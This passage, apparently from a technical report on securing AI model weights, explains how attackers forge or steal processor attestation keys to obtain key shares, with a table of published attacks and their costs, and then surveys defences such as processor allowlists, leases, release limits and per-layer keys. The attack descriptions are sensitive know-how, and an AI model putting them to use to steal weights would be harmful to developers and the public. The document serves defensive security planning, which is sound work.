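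Changing the weight key can help if it happens before the key is stolen. Suppose a thief copies the encrypted file in January, the developer encrypts the weights under a new key in March, and every holder and recipient erases the old one. If the thief breaks into the recipient in June, the key there won't decrypt the January copy. The thief then needs a copy of the new file, which is easy to get for someone inside the customer's building but may be hard for an outsider.

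### A false machine that passes every check

The thefts described so far require breaking into a machine that the developer chose. An attacker who has stolen an attestation key, which a processor uses to sign its reports, can avoid this by forging a report that contains the approved measurement, the holder's fresh challenge and the attacker's own public key. The signature is valid and the certificates lead back to the processor's manufacturer, so each holder encrypts its share with that public key. The attacker can then decrypt the shares and rebuild the weight key on any computer.

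Adding holders doesn't help, because they all receive equally convincing evidence. In the earlier example with 5% risks, the recipient's risk was the chance that someone would break into one particular machine. But if the holders accept any genuine processor of a certain type, the attacker can buy one and extract its key in private.

Researchers showed in 2025 that this is affordable. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They obtained an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date, and could then sign reports for unprotected software. The devices used in two other studies, WireTap and Battering RAM, cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). WireTap took less than 45 minutes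 and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

Chuang and colleagues also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. A share holder normally relies on the processor's report to show that the virtual machine is connected to the right GPU, so if that report is false, a genuine report from the GPU proves very little.

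Two later attacks work without opening the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, which lets a malicious host read and change the memory of an AMD confidential virtual machine and forge its attestation. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret for attestation from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. AMD derives a different attestation key from this secret for each firmware version, so that a flaw in an old version doesn't expose the key of a new one. Someone with the root secret can calculate the keys for all versions, so a holder that requires the latest firmware would still accept a forged attestation report.

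| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Access needed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX attestation keys | physical access to the memory | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | read and write access to SGX-protected memory | physical access to the memory | Intel: out of scope, but a newer memory mode gives some protection |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | physical access and control of the operating system | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
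| Fabricked (2026) | access to an AMD virtual machine's memory; forged attestation | control of the host | AMD: firmware updates |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | the root secret of AMD Milan processors | control of the host and its firmware storage | AMD: acknowledged the first of two flaws and published a security brief |

Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to withstand attackers with physical access, and that it does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the later attack on newer processors does not change this position. SecurityWeek reports that AMD also considers such attacks out of scope. A software update wouldn't solve the problem, because the weakness is in the processor's memory encryption hardware. Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

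Developers of dangerous models therefore need more protection than they can buy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, the top two levels call for enclaves that protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD do not promise this protection for their current server enclaves. The top two levels also require the weight key to be generated and stored inside an enclave, which seems hard to reconcile with giving out shares unless the enclave itself splits the key.

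A thief with an interposer may be able to take a key directly, without forging anything. Chuang and colleagues also took an application's private key directly from an SGX enclave. The virtual machine on the CPU usually receives the weight key and decrypts the weights in ordinary server memory, which these attacks target. Delivering the key straight to the GPU would avoid that exposure.

### Accepting only listed processors

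Holders can make forged reports much less useful by accepting reports only from processors on a list. Each report comes with a manufacturer's certificate that ties the attestation key to one processor. An attacker who steals a key can invent the measurements but cannot make the key appear to belong to a different processor. If the developer lists only the 100 processors in its own fleet, holders will reject any report signed with a key stolen from a server bought online.

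*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) turns the list into a set of certificates. The organisation operating a server signs its processor's permanent identifier, and the verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. On an Intel TDX machine, this added about 5 milliseconds to each check. The identifier stays the same after firmware updates, so the developer doesn't have to enrol the machine again each time, as it would with a list of attestation keys. However, an OpenTitan chip would have to extract the identifier from a certificate, which requires some of the parsing code that a simple list of keys avoids.

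The operator can also revoke its certificate as soon as a server is sold or compromised, without waiting for the processor's manufacturer. Intel has a similar system for its own processors, and AMD has one mainly for cloud providers. Sakurai's method works across manufacturers.

But all of these methods assume that attackers cannot physically reach the listed machines. That assumption fails when the model runs in the customer's building. A dishonest customer could extract the attestation key from the listed server and forge reports in its name. To guard against this, the developer would need physical safeguards, such as a locked cage with an alarm the customer can't disable, or would have to put the server in a data centre run by someone it trusts more.

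### What holders can still do

Share holders can't take back a stolen key, but they can limit how long an honest machine keeps the rebuilt key and how much one theft exposes, and they can help the developer find out sooner.

A short lease limits how long the recipient can use the rebuilt key. The recipient's software is written to erase the key and the weights after, say, 24 hours unless it passes attestation again and renews the lease. If a customer's contract ends at noon on Monday and the holders refuse to renew, the model stops by noon on Tuesday, even if nobody restarts the server. This works only while the recipient runs that software unaltered and has a clock that the host can't slow down. A thief who has already copied the key can ignore the lease. Leases also make the service depend on the holders every day, so if the holders were down for more than 24 hours, every model would stop.

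Limits on releases help against a thief who wants many models or who impersonates a running machine. A limit of 15 releases a month for one model would not stop its theft, because a single release is enough. But if a holder guards 50 models and allows each machine to open only one, a thief who forges one machine's identity would get one model instead of 50. The holder could also refuse a second start-up for a server that is still renewing its lease until a person confirms that the server has restarted. It must keep its records of releases and leases where an attacker cannot roll them back.

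Keeping the holder disconnected also limits releases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this for the key service of particularly risky models. For example, an employee could connect an OpenTitan chip for ten minutes when a server needs to start, then unplug it and lock it away. An attacker with a forged report would have to use the report during those ten minutes. This is practical for a server that restarts once a month, but not if the same chip also issues daily leases.

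Separate keys for different parts of a model reduce the damage from one break-in. *Tessera* mentions a key for each layer as a future extension. A developer could also spread a 60-layer model over six machines with ten layers each, and have the holders give each machine only the key for its layers. If each machine had an independent 5% risk of a break-in, the chance of losing all six parts would be about one in 64 million. The chance of losing at least one part would rise to about 26%, but ten layers alone are not a working model.

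The calculation is too favourable if the six machines run the same software, because one flaw could then expose them all. A customer with all six in one room could also attack them one after another. Each machine also needs its own enclave, whereas a single virtual machine normally serves all the GPUs in a server. Separate keys are therefore most useful when the parts run in different places under different operators, although the traffic between them would slow the generation of every token.

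Logs can show which identity a thief used. Suppose a holder's log records that its share was released to server 7 at 3:12 a.m., but server 7 was in a delivery van at the time. A forged report still contains the identifier of the processor whose key was stolen, so the developer knows which machine to remove from the list and which model to treat as lost. It can then warn others or bring forward a replacement model. The log should be kept where the recipient's operator can't alter it.

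Once a weakness is public, holders can refuse the affected machines. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of their attack on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May. A holder could refuse all Milan processors from 12 May, and a 24-hour lease would force those already running the model to stop by 13 May. But AMD had listed the underlying flaw in a security bulletin in 2021, without technical details, and it remained unclear whether anyone could exploit it in practice. Anyone who had worked out the full attack before Shen and Qin published it could have obtained the shares and would still have the weights.
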